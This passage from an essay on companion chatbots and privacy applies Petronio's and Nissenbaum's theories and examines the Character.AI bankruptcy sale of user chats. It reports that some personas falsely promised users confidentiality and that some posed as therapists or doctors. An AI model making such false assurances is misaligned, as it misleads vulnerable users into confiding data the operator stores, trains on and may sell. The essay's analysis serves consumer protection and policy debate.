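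For adults, the replies that Phillips collected suggest a narrower gap. A rule that requires only a notice may not stop a persona from contradicting it ten minutes later. Legislators could require a truthful answer whenever a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human. The software would sometimes misjudge sincerity and interrupt a story, for example by having an Oscar Wilde character say that it is a language model. That seems a minor problem, because the user can resume the story in the next message, while someone who sincerely asks and gets a false answer may go on to confide in the chatbot believing it is a person.

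## Who holds what the user has confided

The last of the five conditions of human confiding is that the person who hears a secret also keeps it. With a companion chatbot such as Nell, this condition fails as soon as the user sends a message, because the chatbot produces the reply and the operator stores the text.

How much this matters depends on what people can reasonably expect of whoever keeps their secrets. Of two well-known answers, Sandra Petronio's starts from the relationship between people who share a secret, and Helen Nissenbaum's starts from the social setting in which they share it.

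### Confidants as co-owners

Petronio, an American communication scholar, set out communication privacy management theory most fully in the 2002 book *Boundaries of Privacy*. In this theory, people think of private information as something they own. They decide whom to tell by rules that vary with their culture, what they hope to gain and how much they could lose. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner, with some responsibility for the information.

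The co-owners then need to agree on who else may know, how much those people may be told, and how much the confidant may decide alone. Ruth might let Owen tell the course instructor that her brother has had a seizure, but not that she froze. People often leave these rules unspoken, so the confidant has to guess. Petronio uses the term boundary turbulence for what happens when the confidant guesses wrong or breaks a rule. The original owner may then complain, spell out the rule, or tell the confidant less in future.

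The theory requires a confidant who can both agree to a rule and follow it. If the user types "please keep this to yourself", Nell will probably say yes, but her reply doesn't change how long the operator stores the message or which employees can open it. The operator could follow such a rule, but it wrote its own for all users before this one had said anything, and may change it later.

Turbulence doesn't work properly with chatbots either, because people can't respond to a breach they don't know about. Ruth will find out that Owen has talked if somebody else on the course asks her about that evening, but a chatbot user seldom finds out that a contractor has read a conversation or that a developer has trained a model on it.

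A chatbot user can end up with two agreements about the same disclosure, one with the persona and one with the company. The user makes the second by accepting the terms of service. A defender of the theory could compare this to sharing information with a hospital or bank, where people also accept rules they haven't negotiated individually. But unlike a bank, the persona may ask about the user's fears as a friend would and promise to keep the answers to itself.

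### The setting in which people share it

Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, introduced contextual integrity in a 2004 article. On this account, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where somebody shared it, rather than that it stays secret or under that person's control. A doctor may discuss a patient's drinking with a specialist, for example, but not with the patient's employer.

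Nissenbaum compares flows of information by asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what condition it passes from sender to receiver. Changing any one of these can violate the norms. The table applies these questions to Ruth's story, then to a user who confides a similar story in Nell.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
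| Ruth confides in Owen | Ruth | Owen | In confidence |
| The user confides in Nell, as the user experiences it | User | Nell | In confidence |
| The same message, as the software handles it | User | Operator | Under the terms of service |
| The operator sells its business | Operator | Buyer | For payment |

The user's experience matches Ruth's, but the information actually goes to a different recipient, under a different condition. Contextual integrity describes this mismatch better than Petronio's theory does, because it doesn't require the recipient to have agreed to anything.

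Nissenbaum's account is hard to apply to chatbots because it relies on a setting with settled norms. Companion chatbots borrow from friendship, therapy, fiction and ordinary consumer software, whose norms conflict. People expect a writing service to save their stories, but they would be appalled to learn that a friend had been keeping transcripts. A user might act out a fantasy adventure and describe a real bereavement on the same service in the same evening. Nissenbaum judges new practices by whether they serve the purposes of the setting, but to use that test we would first have to decide what a companion chatbot is for.

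Contextual integrity also bears on what a persona does with its memory, even when no outsider sees anything. Suppose a user told Nell in March about a drinking problem. Nell would be considerate to remember it if the user mentions another bad night in June, but she would betray the user by bringing it up while reading a recipe aloud to a kitchen full of guests. The five-day experiment at Google DeepMind could hardly test this, because all its conversations were about relationships and the chatbot had little opportunity to mention a detail in the wrong setting.

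### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) to users, the company proposed to sell, license or dispose of "all or substantially all" of its assets. Its roughly 12 million monthly users spent an average of two hours a day on the service. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, lawsuits from at least seven families over suicides or mental harm hastened the company's financial decline.

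Character.AI stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. Some of the personas had presented themselves as therapists or doctors.

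The company also held information that users had never told it. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), TechCrunch's list of the data includes location details and internal risk scores for some accounts. A friend also forms private opinions about someone who confides in them, but doesn't record those opinions in a form that someone else can buy.

Disney opened the bidding for some of the assets at $20 million. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, thought this deal did not appear to include personal information. A second deal, for the rest of the business, did include it. Court papers listed in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) show that on 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed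 to take on some liabilities.

Smirks and Pangs had been incorporated only the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the bid's backer secret, but the judge let the bid open the auction only if the company named the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. For more than a week, users had been unable to find out who was about to become, in Petronio's terms, a co-owner of their secrets.

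#### The objections and the ombudsman

Forty attorneys general warned the court about the data in October. By late November, 42 opposed the sale, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The attorneys general said the chat histories came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to children. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that they also argued Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data. In their objection of 20 November, they asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on it.

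The company's written promises mattered under American bankruptcy law. Since 2005, the law has specially restricted the sale of customers' personal information, but only if the company's privacy policy in effect when the bankruptcy began prohibited transferring it to outsiders. The sale must then either fit the policy or go through a review in which a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert, advises the court. A company that promised its customers little can therefore face less scrutiny under this rule than one that promised a lot.

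Character.AI argued that no ombudsman was necessary because its policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered a review, and on 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman. Oregon's attorney general claimed some of the credit in a press release (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

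#### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid than its first. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won the assets it had bid for, including a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

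The new owner would receive adults' accounts and chat histories but no accounts of users under 18, which is a substantial concession to the states. This exclusion presumably depends on the ages the company has on record, so the sale could still include the account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult. If it removes the 2.1 million accounts registered to children, about 19 million American accounts remain. The winning bid comes to roughly $1.70 per account, and it also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. One user's secrets are worth so little to a buyer that nobody is likely to have bid in order to read a particular person's confession, but a buyer would also lose little by handling it carelessly.

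Character.AI denies that this is a sale "to a data buyer" and says that user information is moving with the service so that people can keep their characters and conversations. This is a fair point, since closing Character.AI or wiping its histories would probably upset people, as the changes to Replika did in 2023.

But the company could preserve those relationships without moving everybody's conversations. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, proposes in Smalley's article that it ask users whether they want to transfer. Active users who want to keep their companions could agree the next time they log in. Most people who quit the service two years ago would not reply, and they gain nothing from a new owner storing their chats. The deal instead relied on a court order moving the chats without further consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's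 $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

What the new owner may do with the conversations is also uncertain. Saubestre expects the old privacy policy to bind the buyer until users agree to a change, which some might do in return for an incentive. Rijo reports that the privacy promises to users end when the sale closes. Both could be right if the contract's promises end but consumer law still holds the buyer to the policy. The judge could remove the doubt by including duties to users in the order approving the sale.

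### What the personas promised

Some users asked a Character.AI persona whether their conversation was private. Smalley describes a Justice Department filing in which a chatbot answers, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay". Jones reports a similar reply from a test by two consumer groups, in which a persona posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay "just between you and me".

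The company reserved the right in its privacy policy to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets, a clause that Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes from the filing. The US Trustee called the wording ambiguous, because disclosing information is not obviously the same as selling it. The company had last updated the policy on 1 July, when it was, in the Trustee's words, "actively seeking to sell its assets". The Trustee wanted to know how earlier versions had covered sales and how the company had told users of the changes.

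A user who relied on the persona would therefore have expected the company to ask before sharing anything, while the company believed it already had permission. The persona could make a false promise even if nobody at Character.AI wrote one. A language model playing a therapist tends to stay in character and promise confidentiality, and it has no information about the operator's policy unless somebody supplies it.

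These replies don't show how often personas made such promises or how many users believed them. The lawyers who submitted the replies to the court were also arguing for restrictions on the sale. Still, even a few examples show that the company had not reliably prevented such promises.

A false promise of confidentiality is more dangerous than most false claims about being human. Users can often tell from context that a persona is not human, but nothing in a conversation shows where the operator sends what they type. The promise also comes when a user is deciding whether to confide something. On Petronio's theory, the user is sensible to agree on a privacy rule before sharing the information, but the chatbot can't enforce that rule. The "reciprocal" chatbot that Zhan and colleagues built to collect personal details also made such promises.

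### Gossip, law and encryption

A fair comparison would set real operators against real friends, who don't always keep secrets. In 1997 the psychologists Véronique Christophe and Bernard Rimé reported that people who had listened to someone's emotional experience had usually told somebody else about it. When Owen gossips, he is likely to be talking to people who know Ruth, and their opinion matters more to her than that of an engineer in another country. Someone hiding a pregnancy from their parents may well be safer telling a chatbot with a mediocre privacy policy than telling a cousin.

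Companies are also subject to rules that friends are not. Under European data protection law, people can require a company to erase their personal data, with some exceptions, and Californians have a similar right. Ruth can't make Owen forget what she told him. Regulators can inspect a company's records and fine it.

One limit on these powers is that a company may have used the conversations before it deletes them. Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that models can retain personal information, which others can sometimes recover. Deleting a chat would not by itself remove it from a model trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, has therefore ordered some companies to destroy the models as well. In 2022 it did so with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over models built on data from children under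 13. The attorneys general cited such cases to the bankruptcy court. This remedy protects users but could destroy the product that a bidder wants to buy.

A court can also stop a company from deleting conversations. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including those users had asked it to delete. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. The order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete, though the company had not misled anyone about its deletion practices and the users were not parties to the lawsuit.

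Bankruptcy weakens legal penalties in a different way. A fine, the substitute for a hostage, deters a company only if it expects to be around to pay it, and a company that can't pay its existing debts has less to fear from another. The Character.AI sale still needs a judge's approval, an ombudsman is advising on it, and the company has had to leave out children's accounts. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, therefore overstates the problem when she describes bankruptcy, in a quote in the center's *AI Weekly*, as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". But it took pressure from federal officials and most of the states to secure the review, and users of a smaller service might not attract so much attention.

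Encryption doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour, but it is harder to use with a chatbot than with a friend. When two people exchange end-to-end encrypted messages, only their own devices need to read the text. A chatbot operator's computers normally have to read the user's messages to generate a reply. The operator can encrypt the stored history with a key that only the user holds, which protects old conversations from a thief or a later buyer, provided the operator keeps no other copy. Users who want more protection can run a language model on their own computer, so their messages never reach an operator, though the companion may be less capable.

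### What a chatbot could truthfully disclose

Human confidants sometimes have to explain the limits of their discretion. A therapist typically tells a patient at the first session that what they say is confidential, with exceptions such as a serious danger to somebody's life. The patient learns nothing intimate about the therapist, but can decide what to say knowing who might hear it.

A chatbot could do something similar by disclosing who can read the conversation, how long the operator keeps it and what the operator uses it for. If a user asked Nell to keep a secret, she might reply: "I can't promise that. The company stores our conversation until you delete it, and some of its staff can read it. It also trains its models on chats like this one, and if someone buys the company, they may get our conversation too." The details would differ between services, but unlike an invented seaside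 childhood, they would be true, and a regulator could check them.

The operator would have to put the facts into the persona's instructions, because the model has no other source for them, and update them whenever its practices changed. A question about how long a conversation is kept may have different answers for the visible chat history, the notes that Nell uses as memory and the backup copies, while a model trained on the conversation may retain traces of it indefinitely. The operator also can't know what a future owner will do, and Nell would have to say so rather than guess.

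A notice at sign-up comes before most users have anything to confide, and a paragraph about data storage would be a cruel response to someone who has just described a death. A short statement before the first personal conversation, with a full answer whenever the user asks, would largely avoid both problems.

Users might well confide less if an operator admits to keeping everything they say, since some people in the "stranger" and "companion" experiment were more at ease with a chatbot that said it would forget them. A competitor whose persona promises secrecy would keep users more at ease. Experimenters could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to an accurate statement about what the operator keeps, a vague one or none, then comparing what they disclose.

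Competition gives operators little reason to volunteer these facts, so legislators may have to require disclosure. The notices required by companion chatbot laws mainly cover whether the user is talking to software. Legislators could also make a persona's assurances binding, so that a promise of secrecy in the chat would override a looser clause in the privacy policy. Operators bound by such promises would soon stop their personas from making them.
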